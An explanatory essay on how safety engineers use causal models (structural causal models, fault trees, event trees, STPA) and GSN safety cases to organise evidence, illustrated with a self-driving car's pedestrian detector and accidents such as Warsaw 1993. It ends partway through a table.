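# Causal models in safety engineering and how they organise the evidence for a safety claim

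## Hazards, causal models and assurance arguments

Safety engineers try to keep technical systems, such as railway signals and infusion pumps, from harming people. They can rarely show that a system is safe by observing whether it causes harm in use, so they build causal models, which set out how defects and outside conditions can lead to harm and where a protective measure would interrupt the sequence. They use these models to organise tests, analyses and field data into an argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Most of the vocabulary comes from hardware and conventional software, and much of the recent work concerns automated driving.

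Suppose a self-driving car relies on a camera and software to find pedestrians in its path. To support the claim that the car is safe enough to drive through a town, the manufacturer might cite a detector that found 99 per cent of the pedestrians in a test set, a radar that can stop the car when the camera fails, or several million kilometres driven without a serious accident. The test result is weak evidence if the missed pedestrians were all walking at night and the car drives mostly at night, and the radar adds little protection if whatever disables the camera also disables the radar. Judging what each item contributes therefore requires an account of how the detector comes to miss a pedestrian and what happens when it does.

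### From a defect to a hazard

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. For the car, one hazard is travelling towards a pedestrian without braking. This is a hazard rather than a harm because the pedestrian may still jump clear. A single component can produce opposite hazards. In *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, Gleirscher and Carlan (2017) analyse a train's door controller, whose hazardous events include a departure with open doors and a door that stays shut in an emergency. Similarly, if engineers tune the detector for the car's pedestrian camera to miss nobody, it will also report pedestrians who are not there, and the car will brake hard in front of a lorry.

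In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues define risk as expected loss. If a hazard arises once in 100,000 kilometres and one case in ten ends in an injury, the risk is one injury per million kilometres. To judge whether that risk is acceptable, someone has to set an acceptance criterion, the level that the system must reach. A common British rule is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

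*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the usual terms for what happens inside the system. A failure is an event in which the system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a later failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying it depends on the analyst's judgement. For example, a defective line of code results from a programmer's slip, which may itself result from a deadline, and the analyst decides how far back to trace the causes.

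Suppose the camera's exposure software contains a defect that matters only below a certain level of light. The fault is dormant by day and becomes active at dusk, when it produces an error, an image too dark to use. That error leads to another, a list of nearby objects with no pedestrian on it. The camera unit fails when it passes this list to the route planner. For the planner, this failure is an external fault, and the chain starts again one level up. The planner's map of the road is wrong, and the car does not brake. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie calls the links activation (fault to error), propagation (error to failure) and causation (failure to the next fault). Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system, because later steps do not need the wrong part of the state, something overwrites it, or redundancy masks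 it.

A safety measure is anything engineers add to prevent a fault, stop its propagation or limit the harm. Coding rules for the exposure software, a radar that can trigger the brakes on its own and a lower top speed are safety measures that act at different points in the chain from fault to harm. Avižienis and colleagues list four means of making a system dependable. Fault prevention and fault tolerance enable the system to deliver trustworthy service. Fault removal and fault forecasting build confidence that it can do so, although removing a fault also changes the system.

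The chain from fault to error to failure is harder to apply to a detector that learned from data, which may miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume although nothing in it is broken. The 2004 definition of failure partly covers this case, since a service can also fail because its specification described the intended function inadequately. Engineers of automated cars now call such a weakness a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it, here the costume, a triggering condition.

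### A causal model of a missed pedestrian

To calculate with the chain, an engineer needs variables. Take only those encounters in which a pedestrian stands in the lane and the car still has room to stop, and let three variables each be 0 or 1. L is 1 when the light is low, M is 1 when the camera misses the pedestrian, and H is 1 when the hazard arises and the car keeps going. The causal graph is

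L → M → H

A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles whose arrows mark possible direct causal influence. Even a graph this small requires decisions, such as where to set the threshold for "low light". Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, note that an American definition of heavy rain starts above 7.6 millimetres in an hour, while the German weather service's starts above 10. They warn that a badly chosen threshold may hide a causal effect from the analysis. Restricting the graph to pedestrians already in the lane is also a decision, since a narrower context makes the graph simpler but means it covers fewer situations.

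The graph contains no numbers. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable and a probability distribution over background factors, which are everything the modeller leaves out of the graph. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives the general equation as vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ). The function fᵢ determines a variable's value, vᵢ, from its direct causes in the graph, paᵢ, and its own background factors, uᵢ. The arrow denotes assignment, so the right side determines the left but not the reverse.

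The equations for the camera might be as follows. To keep the arithmetic readable, the figures are invented and much worse than anyone would tolerate in a real car.

- L ← U₁, where U₁ is 1 in 20 per cent of encounters and 0 otherwise.
- M ← 1 if U₂ exceeds 0.99 in good light, or 0.90 in low light. U₂ is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 that stands for how hard this pedestrian is to detect, given clothing, posture and background.
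- H ← 1 if M = 1 and U₃ = 1. U₃ is 1 when the radar would fail to stop the car, which happens in 10 per cent of encounters.

The three background factors vary independently, so the camera misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in good light and 10 per cent in low light, or 2.8 per cent overall, and the hazard arises in 28 out of 10,000 encounters. An engineer who has those probabilities but no equations can attach them to the graph as tables. The result is a causal Bayesian network, which is enough for many purposes.

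### Observing, intervening and looking back

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. The small model is enough to show that questions at these levels have different answers.

Association concerns what we can infer from observation. Suppose a log shows that the camera missed a pedestrian. The camera misses a pedestrian in 2.8 per cent of encounters, and low light accounts for 2 of those 2.8 percentage points. The probability that the light was low is therefore 2/2.8, or about 71 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before we knew of the miss.

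Suppose that a test engineer picks encounters at random and switches the detector off, which sets M to 1. The probability of low light stays at 20 per cent, because switching off the detector does not affect the light. Pearl's notation for this intervention is do(M=1). To compute its effects, we replace the equation for M with M = 1 and leave all the other equations alone. In symbols, P(L=1 | M=1) is 0.71, while P(L=1 | do(M=1)) is 0.20.

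Engineers care about the do-operator mainly because fitting a safety measure is an intervention. If the manufacturer adds lamps that guarantee good light, written as do(L=0), the hazard falls from 28 to 10 encounters in 10,000. The daytime logs give the same figure in this model because nothing influences both the light and the hazard. If something did, it would be a confounder, and the figure from the logs could be misleading.

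Koopmann and colleagues apply the same reasoning to slippery roads. They treat a friction coefficient of 0.4 or less as the dangerous condition and consider a rule that the car must not operate when precipitation reaches 10 millimetres an hour and the temperature is at or below freezing. They ask whether intervening on the weather variables makes low friction rarer, or weakens its effect on the braking and steering that a situation demands. They contrast this rule with one that always keeps the car five metres from other road users, which would improve the averages but give a manufacturer no ground for claiming that the car copes with ice. Calculation matters here partly because experiments are so restricted. As Koopmann and colleagues point out, nobody could justify making black ice on a public road.

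Counterfactual questions are about a particular event that has already happened. For example, one night the light was low, the camera missed a pedestrian, the radar did not react and the car kept going. Would the hazard have arisen in good light? *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) sets out three steps for answering such a question: abduction, action and prediction.

1. Abduction: work out what the event reveals about the background factors. Here U₂ must exceed 0.90, and U₃ must be 1.
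2. Action: set the light to good, L = 0, and keep those background factors.
3. Prediction: run the equations again. The camera still misses the pedestrian only if U₂ exceeds 0.99, which has a probability of one in ten, and the radar fails as before.

So the probability that the hazard would have arisen anyway is 10 per cent. Across encounters in general, the probability under the intervention do(L=0) is 0.1 per cent. The first figure is a hundred times higher because the event has already shown that the pedestrian was hard to detect and that the radar was not going to help.

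This last answer depends on the equations in a way that the others do not. Suppose that how hard something is to detect in low light and how hard it is to detect in good light depend on separate, independent background factors. The probability tables and the effects of every intervention stay the same, but the counterfactual answer drops from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) therefore treats a Bayesian network as sufficient for association and a causal Bayesian network as sufficient for intervention, but requires a structural causal model for counterfactuals. Engineers are somewhat better placed than doctors because a simulator can replay the same scene with only the light changed, though they still have to assume that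 the replay held everything else fixed.

### The missing arrow

A modeller takes a larger risk by leaving an arrow out of a causal graph than by drawing one. Drawing L → M allows light to affect detection by any amount, including none. Leaving out an arrow from L to H rules out every effect of light on the hazard except the one that passes through the camera. According to Koopmann and colleagues, the causal information comes from the absence of arrows. Pearl gives the limiting case, a graph of three variables with an arrow between every pair, which no data on those variables could contradict.

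The missing arrow from L to H, by contrast, can be tested against data. Among encounters in which the camera missed the pedestrian, the car should fail to stop in 10 per cent of cases, in good light and low light alike. Suppose the manufacturer now replaces the radar with a second camera, which fails in 10 per cent of cases in good light but 40 per cent in low light. Light then affects the hazard through the backup as well as the main camera, so the graph needs an arrow from L to H, and the hazard rises from 28 to 88 encounters in 10,000. An engineer who kept the old graph and measured the backup only in good light would still report 28.

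Treating the background factors as independent is the same sort of assumption. Where two of them may vary together, modellers draw a dashed double-headed arrow between the variables those factors affect. Omitting the arrow here means assuming that nothing outside the model, such as heavy spray, hides the pedestrian from the camera and disables the radar at the same time.

### Claims, evidence and the safety case

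The graph and its numbers don't yet justify a claim about the system, because the graph may be wrong and the numbers need a source. Justifying a claim requires an assurance argument, which is the reasoning from evidence and stated assumptions to the claim. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the camera misses at most one pedestrian in ten in low light". Evidence is the material that people cite for a claim, such as a test report, an analysis or a record from the field. An assumption is a statement that the argument uses without supporting it. A safety case is an assurance argument for safety together with its evidence, for a stated use and environment. If the manufacturer moves the car from town streets to country roads, the car needs a new safety case.

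Many engineers draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current reference is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). In GSN, a rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how the claims below it together support the claim above. A circle holds a "solution", which is a reference to an item of evidence, and an oval marked A holds an assumption. Arrows with solid heads (SupportedBy) run from a claim down to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads (InContextOf) attach context and assumptions.

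Set out as a table instead of a drawing, a small argument for the car might look like this:

| Label | Element | Content | Arrow from |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The car is acceptably safe with regard to pedestrians | (top claim) |
| C1 | Context | Town streets, up to 50 km/h, day and night | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue over each hazard in turn | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | The list of hazards is complete | S1 |
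| G2 | Goal | The car keeps going towards a pedestrian in at most 30 of 10,000 encounters | S1 |
| A2 | Assumption | At most 20 per cent of encounters happen in low light | G2 |
| G3 | Goal | The camera misses at most 1 per cent of pedestrians in good light and 10 per cent in low light | G2 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Report on detection tests | G3 |
| G4 | Goal | The radar fails to stop the car after at most 10 per cent of misses, in either light | G2 |
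| Sn2 | Solution | Report on braking tests with the detector switched off | G4 |
| G5 | Goal, undeveloped | The car does not brake hard without cause | S1 |

The arithmetic supports G2, because G3, G4 and A2 together allow at most 28 cases in 10,000. G5 would carry a small hollow diamond, the symbol for an argument that nobody has developed yet, so readers can see at once that the assurance case is unfinished. The notation is useful largely because it makes such gaps visible. Using it does not make an argument true, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states explicitly.

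### Influence and support

A GSN diagram and a causal graph are easy to confuse because both are directed graphs without cycles and both include cameras and radars, but their arrows mean different things. The arrow from L to M in the causal graph means that light influences whether the camera misses a pedestrian, while the arrow from G3 to Sn1 in the GSN diagram means that the test report supports the claim about the camera.

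We can tell a causal link from a supporting link in the argument by asking what would happen if one end changed. If the test report were lost, G3 would lose its support and a regulator would be right to refuse it, but the camera would miss as many pedestrians as before. If a mechanic fitted the lamps without telling anyone, the hazard would become rarer, but the written argument would be no stronger.

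In a causal graph, a test result is an effect of the fault that the test looks for. Let F be the exposure fault and T the test result, so that the graph is F → T. Suppose that 20 per cent of cameras have the fault, that the test detects it 90 per cent of the time, and that 5 per cent of sound cameras fail the test by mistake. When a camera passes, the probability that it has the fault drops from 20 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. If a dishonest tester instead stamps "pass" on every report, an intervention written do(T=pass), the probability stays at 20 per cent. The stamp does not cause or prevent the fault in either case. A result can support a claim about the fault only because the fault influences the result, so a result set by hand provides no support.

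Developers can repair the camera after a bad test result, and the test then influences later cameras through that repair. A causal graph of the development process would need an arrow for this influence, but the influence does not change whether the camera already in the car has a fault.

Mixing up the two relations causes practical problems. Hawkins and colleagues complain that safety cases include anything that might bear on safety, and grow so large that reviewers can no longer find the weak steps. They would restrict the safety argument to claims with a direct role in the causal chain to the hazard, and include test reports only as evidence or context. A separate confidence argument would address whether a report can be trusted, for example whether the tests covered enough cases or the testers had the right version of the software. They apply the proposal to a hypothetical infusion pump,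 which suggests that it is feasible but doesn't show that reviewers would catch more mistakes.

Gleirscher and Carlan derive the claims in a safety argument from the causal analysis. In their train example, the doors may be open at departure if the optical encoder and the additional infrared sensors are both faulty. The argument then needs a claim that a redesign with more robust sensors removes this combination of faults. It also needs supporting claims that the engineers identified the right requirements, implemented them and verified the result. They tried an early version of the method on 18 master's students, and four of the six groups could use it directly. This small trial tested whether people can follow the method, but not whether the resulting arguments are sound.

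A whole causal model can also serve as an item of evidence in an argument. The sample solution in the GSN standard is a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to produce a hazard. Anything the modeller assumed by leaving out an arrow then becomes an assumption of the argument, whether or not anyone records it in an oval. In the argument for the car, the missing arrow from light to hazard corresponds to the words "in either light" in G4. If all the braking tests behind Sn2 took place by day, that part of G4 has no evidence to support it, and the diagram does not show the gap.

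## Fault trees and other classical analyses as causal models

Engineers drew causal models of accidents decades before anyone wrote structural equations for them. H. A. Watson developed the fault tree at Bell Laboratories in 1962 to analyse the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, and the method later spread to aircraft, nuclear power stations and chemical plants. Failure modes and effects analysis, event trees and bow-tie diagrams also describe how failures lead to harm. The four methods differ mainly in where the analyst starts and in whether the analyst then follows the causal arrows forwards or backwards.

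### Reasoning forwards and backwards

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of the system. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail, called its failure modes, and works out how each would affect the rest of the system. For a car that finds pedestrians with a camera and a radar, one failure mode is a frozen camera image. Its effect is an out-of-date list of objects, which may be harmless at a red light but dangerous at 50 km/h. Analysts usually consider failure modes one at a time, so the method is good at finding single failures that lead to a hazard but often misses combinations.

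A fault tree works backwards from a hazard or other undesired event, called the top event. The analyst asks what could cause it, then what could cause those causes, and stops at events that need no further explanation for the analysis. In their train example, Gleirscher and Carlan work backwards from a departure with open doors. They also work forwards from a door controller that calculates the wrong door position, and derive a requirement that the controller detect inconsistent data.

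An event tree starts from a single initiating event and follows what happens next in order of time. Suppose the car has overlooked a pedestrian in its lane, which happens in 3 encounters out of 10,000. The tree branches first on whether she steps clear, which she does in 60 per cent of cases, and then on whether the car is travelling below 30 km/h, which it is in half. The branch that ends in a fast collision has a probability of 0.0003 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6 in 100,000.

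A bow-tie diagram would put the failure to notice the pedestrian in the middle, with its causes branching to the left, as in a fault tree, and its possible consequences branching to the right, as in an event tree. Engineers draw safety measures as barriers across the branches. A heater that keeps the camera lens free of ice goes on the left because it helps prevent the failure, and a soft bumper goes on the right because it limits the injury.

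A single causal graph can hold the results of all four methods, because the direction in which an analyst reasons doesn't change the direction of causation. For example, a frozen image leads to a missing pedestrian whether the analyst starts from the cause or the effect.

### A fault tree for a missed pedestrian

Take a car with better sensors than the one in the earlier example. Its camera misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in the lane and its radar misses 2 per cent. A fusion program merges the two lists of objects and should keep any pedestrian whom either sensor has found, but in one encounter in 10,000 it fails and drops her. The fault tree looks like this:

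```
T: pedestrian missed
└── OR
    ├── AND
    │   ├── C: camera misses her    (0.01)
    │   └── R: radar misses her     (0.02)
    └── F: fusion program fails     (0.0001)
```

The output of an AND gate occurs only if everything directly below it occurs. The output of an OR gate occurs if anything directly below it does. C, R and F are the base events, which the analyst does not break down further.

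A cut set is a combination of base events that is enough to produce the top event. It is minimal if removing any event would leave a combination that is no longer enough. To find the minimal cut sets, we start at the top and replace each gate with its inputs. The OR gate gives two alternatives, "both sensors miss her" and F. The AND gate then turns "both sensors miss her" into the pair {C, R}. The minimal cut sets are therefore {C, R} and {F}. The combination {C, F} is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because F is enough without C.

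If the base events are independent, the probabilities follow by multiplication and addition:

- P(C and R) = 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002
- P(T) = 0.0002 + 0.0001 − 0.0002 × 0.0001 = 0.00029998, or about 0.0003

The subtracted term corrects for encounters in which both cut sets occur, since the sum would count them twice. Engineers often omit it because it is tiny and leaving it out makes the estimate slightly too pessimistic.

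The radar fails 200 times as often as the fusion program, but the fusion program accounts for a third of the missed pedestrians because it has no backup. An engineer who looked only at the failure rates would probably start by improving the radar.

### The gates as structural equations

We can rewrite the tree as a structural causal model:

- C ← U₁, R ← U₂ and F ← U₃, where the background factors are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0001.
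- B ← C × R, so B is 1 when both sensors miss the pedestrian.
- T ← B + F − B × F, so T is 1 when B or F is 1.

All the chance in this model enters through the base events. Once C, R and F have their values, the gates determine the rest.

To find the effect of a perfect radar, we replace the equation for R with R = 0, which is the intervention do(R=0). B is then always 0, T equals F, and the car misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 instead of 3. A perfect camera would have the same effect, because the cut set {C, R} requires both sensors to fail. This is true even though the real camera is twice as good as the real radar. Further spending on sensors cannot reduce the figure below 1 in 10,000.

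The radar's importance looks very different if it is unplugged, do(R=1), because every camera miss then becomes a missed pedestrian. P(T) rises to 0.0101, about 34 times the original figure. How much a component matters therefore depends on whether the engineer is considering improving it or losing it, and several causal importance measures exist for such comparisons.

These answers came from interventions, but in a fault tree we could also have read them off observations. The two quantities are:

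- P(T=1 | R=r) = Σ P(T=1 | r, c, f) × P(c, f | r)
- P(T=1 | do(R=r)) = Σ P(T=1 | r, c, f) × P(c, f)

Each sum runs over the possible values c and f of the camera and fusion events. The two lines differ only in the last factor. If the base events are independent, the radar's state gives no information about the camera or the fusion program, so P(c, f | r) equals P(c, f) and the two sums are equal. The miss rate in logs of encounters in which the radar happened to find the pedestrian would then be 1 in 10,000, the same as in a test with a perfect radar.

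Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, point out that this agreement holds only in the causal direction, from base events to top event. It fails in the other direction, as it did for low light and the camera's misses in the earlier example. Here the radar misses about 67 per cent of the pedestrians the car misses, but only 2 per cent of those a technician deletes at random from the final list.

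If the sensors' failures are not independent, the logs can also mislead about the effect of losing a sensor. Suppose that heavy spray affects both sensors, so that the radar misses 20 per cent of the pedestrians whom the camera misses, while the overall miss rates stay at 1 per cent for the camera and 2 per cent for the radar. Among encounters in which the radar missed the pedestrian, the camera now misses 10 per cent, because spray was probably present. If a test engineer switches the radar off at random, the camera still misses only 1 per cent. Someone who used the logs to estimate how often the camera would miss pedestrians without the radar would therefore overstate the rate roughly tenfold. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.02, as if the failures were independent, would put the rate at which both sensors miss a pedestrian at a tenth of its true value.

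### Assumptions behind the calculation

An engineer calculating with a fault tree makes four assumptions, two of which are that events are independent and that each event either happens or does not. If a radar first detects the pedestrian when she is eight metres away, it has detected her too late, and the analyst has to classify this as either a detection or a miss.

Gansch and colleagues show what an engineer gains by relaxing these two assumptions. They model a perception system with two sensors and a fusion step, first as a fault tree and then as a causal Bayesian network. The base events of the tree are triggering conditions, such as dense traffic or a small object. In the tree, the probability that an object is largely hidden is fixed at 10 per cent. In the network, occlusion has three levels and depends on traffic and object size. The probability that an object is largely hidden is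 27 per cent for a small object in dense traffic and 1 per cent for a large object in light traffic, but the average is still 10 per cent.

The gates also become probabilistic. When both sensors miss the object, the fusion step misses it in 95 per cent of cases rather than always, because a model of objects rather than pixels leaves out details that sometimes change the outcome. Gansch and colleagues made up the probabilities, though they consider them close to a realistic application, and they leave validation on real data to future work. Their example shows that a network can express dependencies that an ordinary fault tree cannot. It does not show whether engineers could reliably estimate all the extra probabilities, since the table for occlusion alone has nine rows where the tree needs one number per level.

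A third assumption is that the causes form no loops. Influence in a fault tree runs only from the base events to the top event. But the car's braking changes its distance from the pedestrian, which changes what the sensors report and therefore whether the car keeps braking.

The calculation also depends on a complete list of causes. Suppose both sensors detect a person pushing a bicycle, but the software mistakes the person for a parked motorcycle, and the car misses a further 5 pedestrians in 10,000 this way. The true rate is then 8 in 10,000 instead of 3. The engineer could not detect the error from the calculation, because leaving a cause out of the tree has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Measuring C, R and F more precisely would make the wrong figure look more trustworthy without correcting it.

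### The inherited principles

Several rules of conventional safety engineering are easy to state in terms of cut sets. For example, a system should tolerate any single failure, which means that no minimal cut set should have only one member. Engineers in civil aviation use cut sets to demonstrate that no single failure leads to a catastrophe. The pedestrian detector breaks the rule because {F} is a minimal cut set. If the manufacturer adds an independent check that overlooks 1 per cent of the fusion program's mistakes, {F} becomes a pair with a probability of one in a million, and the car misses about 2 pedestrians in 10,000.

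Defence in depth extends the same idea to several layers of protection, so that an accident requires several things to go wrong together. Whether an extra layer helps depends on whether it fails independently of the others and whether it adds new ways for the system to fail. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its computer-based control system. Every software problem found in flight testing came from the part that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. The fusion program in our tree is similar, because a car needs it only if it has more than one sensor.

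Another rule is that effort should be proportionate to risk. Aviation engineers allow a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition, and at most one in ten million for a less severe condition classed as "hazardous". They also apply stricter development methods to equipment that could cause a catastrophic condition.

For software, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, look for what the standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment have in common. They arrive at four principles and a further one that applies to all of them, and they call the result "4+1". In active form, the principles are:

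1. Developers define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to system hazards.
2. They maintain the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into more detailed ones.
3. They satisfy the requirements.
4. They identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.
5. (The "+1") They establish confidence in all this commensurate with the software's contribution to system risk.

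A 1993 landing at Warsaw shows most clearly why the second principle is needed. The Airbus A320's software was sensibly required to keep the spoilers and thrust reversers from deploying in the air. The detailed requirements allowed the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and the thrust reversers only on the weight condition. The aircraft touched down banked to the right, so only one side carried weight, and its wheel skimmed over the wet runway without reaching the required speed. The software followed its detailed requirements and held back the braking, and two people died. In causal terms, the designers had used weight and wheel speed as indicators that the aircraft was on the ground, but rain and a tailwind made it possible for the aircraft to be on the ground without meeting either condition.

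The other principles have similar histories. Some infusion pumps registered a single key press as several, so 10 millilitres an hour could become 100. A general requirement that the software be "correct" might never have addressed this failure. Before the Mars Polar Lander was lost, engineers had not adequately tested its software against brief false signals from the touchdown sensors, and the software probably shut down the descent engines too early.

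The fourth principle covers behaviour that emerges from the design. On a Boeing 777 flying from Perth in 2005, the software had correctly ignored an accelerometer that had failed about four years earlier, but a restart erased the record of that failure. When the backup accelerometer failed too, the software started using the broken one again. The crew received false warnings, and the autopilot issued dangerous commands. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the standards are weakest here because they treat hazard analysis as a system-level task and require little of it during software development.

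To explain the "+1", Hawkins and colleagues compare two computers. Losing the Boeing 777's primary flight computer could mean losing control of the aircraft, with nothing else to prevent it, so its developers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a separate hard-wired system can protect the reactor if the computerised one fails. The two systems' failure modes are sufficiently independent that the engineers could accept less evidence for the computerised one. An error about independence would therefore make the calculated risk too low and also lead the engineers to collect too little evidence about each part. *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) uses the principles as a basis for safety arguments.

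### Applying the principles to a learned component

Each principle becomes harder to follow when the software is a neural network that learned to detect pedestrians from labelled images. Engineers can still derive a maximum miss rate from the hazard, but they cannot write a complete description of what the network must find, which would have to include a person lying on the road and a worker hidden behind plywood. They use machine learning largely because nobody has such a description.

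When developers break down a requirement for ordinary software, they give each subprogram its own requirement, which a reviewer can compare with the one it came from. For a neural network, they write requirements for the training data instead of the individual layers, for example that a fifth of the images must show night scenes. A reviewer can check whether the data meet this requirement but cannot deduce from it that the trained detector will meet its required miss rate, so the link between the two requirements is an empirical claim.

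The safety claim therefore depends mostly on testing. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent encounters without a single miss. The result applies only to the mixture of weather, clothing and streets from which they drew those encounters, and to the version of the network they tested.

The fourth principle is harder to apply when analysts have less to examine. In the Boeing's software, the record of faulty sensors and the restart were identifiable parts of the design, so someone could have asked how one affected the other. If a detector has come to rely partly on the stripes of a zebra crossing, no line of code will mention zebra crossings, and tests on crossings will look excellent.

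It is also unclear what "more confidence" should mean. For ordinary critical software, developers often measure how much of the code their tests execute. A single photograph can execute nearly every line of a neural network's code, so complete coverage is almost no evidence of how the network will treat the next photograph.

Engineers in the dependability tradition usually respond by relying on the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that they understand almost completely. This works well where the simple system can recognise danger by itself, for example when it limits speed near a school. It works less well for pedestrians, because the simple system would itself have to detect the pedestrian that the learned component missed. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) also identifies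 gaps between what assurance now achieves for autonomous AI-based systems and the level of integrity expected of conventional ones. It examines where the uncertainty in the assurance arguments comes from and identifies extensions to current practice that, in combination, "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Leveson (2004) raises a more general objection, which applies even to systems without learned components. She argues in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* that the traditional methods concentrate on failure events in static designs and treat causality as linear. They therefore deal badly with accidents that arise from interactions between parts that have not failed.

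One of Leveson's examples is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. By coincidence, catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low rate, as specified. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the atmosphere. Leveson observes that more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

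What happened can still be called a failure in the older vocabulary, since Avižienis and colleagues also count failures that stem from an inadequate specification. The instruction to freeze the controls was then a fault, and the oil signal activated it. But this doesn't help the analyst much. An analyst going through the computer's failure modes will consider a crash or a wrong output, and is unlikely to write down "follows its instructions".

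Leveson also criticises fault trees with boxes labelled "Software Fails", such as box F in our tree, which she considers useless and misleading. A program does not wear out, so the figure of 0.0001 cannot be a failure rate like a relay's. For example, the fusion program might lose track of a pedestrian whenever two people cross paths in front of the car. The figure would then reflect how often people cross paths on the streets where the engineers took their measurements, and it could be a hundred times higher outside a football stadium.

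Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, extends the argument to the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. While operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance, the ethylbenzene they used to warm it reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst pellets and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas. The operators, who had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat. In Leveson's account, the pressure destroyed the reactor and a separation vessel even though the safety features worked as designed.

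Her alternative is to treat safety as a control problem. In her theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a controller, which may be a program, an operator or a manager, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, its internal picture of the state of the process. An accident can happen when that picture is wrong, even if every part works. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns the theory into a four-step method, which we can apply to the car.

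1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is an injured pedestrian, and the hazard is a car that travels towards her without braking.
2. Draw the control structure. The driving software commands the brakes, the brakes change the car's motion, and the sensors report back to the software. The process model is the software's list of nearby objects.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. Analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give a command, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to end it too soon. Here, releasing the brakes is unsafe while a pedestrian may still be in the lane.
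4. Find scenarios that would lead to each unsafe action. Suppose the pedestrian walks behind a stationary van that blocks part of the lane. The sensors lose sight of her, the software deletes her from the list after half a second to get rid of phantom objects, and the car releases its brakes just before she reappears.

The fault tree contains no event for this scenario, in which the camera and the radar both found the pedestrian and the fusion program merged their lists correctly. An analyst could add the event once somebody had thought of it, so the advantage of STPA is that it prompts people to think of it.

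Evidence for that advantage is thin. The *STPA Primer* says that STPA identifies a superset of the causes that other techniques find. No comparison could establish this in general, because the result depends on who does the analysis. In HAZOP, one of those other techniques, teams ask what would follow from deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe. Leveson herself acknowledges that there are very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP, and that inexperienced STPA teams and very simple applications weaken many of the published ones.

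The study she considers best, by Jamal and colleagues in 2022, examined a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. Experienced teams applied each method without knowing that the system had flaws. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a requirement, about the cut-off of a seal-gas valve, that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The researchers thought the main difference between the methods was what the HAZOP had not adequately considered. The study covers only one system, and the STPA team worked after the fire, although its members did not know about it and used only the design information available before operation.

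In STAMP, Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, without using the probability of failures. A completed STPA analysis can therefore support the claim in an assurance argument that engineers searched systematically for unsafe braking commands, but the manufacturer still needs a probabilistic model to support the claim that the car misses at most 3 pedestrians in 10,000.

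### Unrolling the loop

On the part of the objection that concerns feedback, someone who prefers causal graphs can reply that a graph can represent feedback without a cycle if every variable has a separate copy for each minute. Temperature and cooling water flow affect each other, so a graph with only one copy of each has a cycle. With separate copies, the temperature now affects the flow a minute later, and that flow affects the temperature after that, so all the arrows point forwards in time.

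The English reactor is a good test. Let θₜ be its temperature at minute t and wₜ the flow of water, and take these invented equations:

- θₜ₊₁ ← θₜ + 10 − 2wₜ
- wₜ₊₁ ← wₜ if the alarm is on at minute t. Otherwise, if the temperature is at least 80 degrees, the flow increases by 1, up to a maximum of 5.

The reactor starts at 80 degrees with a flow of 1. The table compares a normal run with one in which the oil alarm comes on at minute 1 and stays on.

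| Minute | Water, no alarm | Temperature, no alarm | Water, alarm from minute 1 | Temperature, alarm from minute 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
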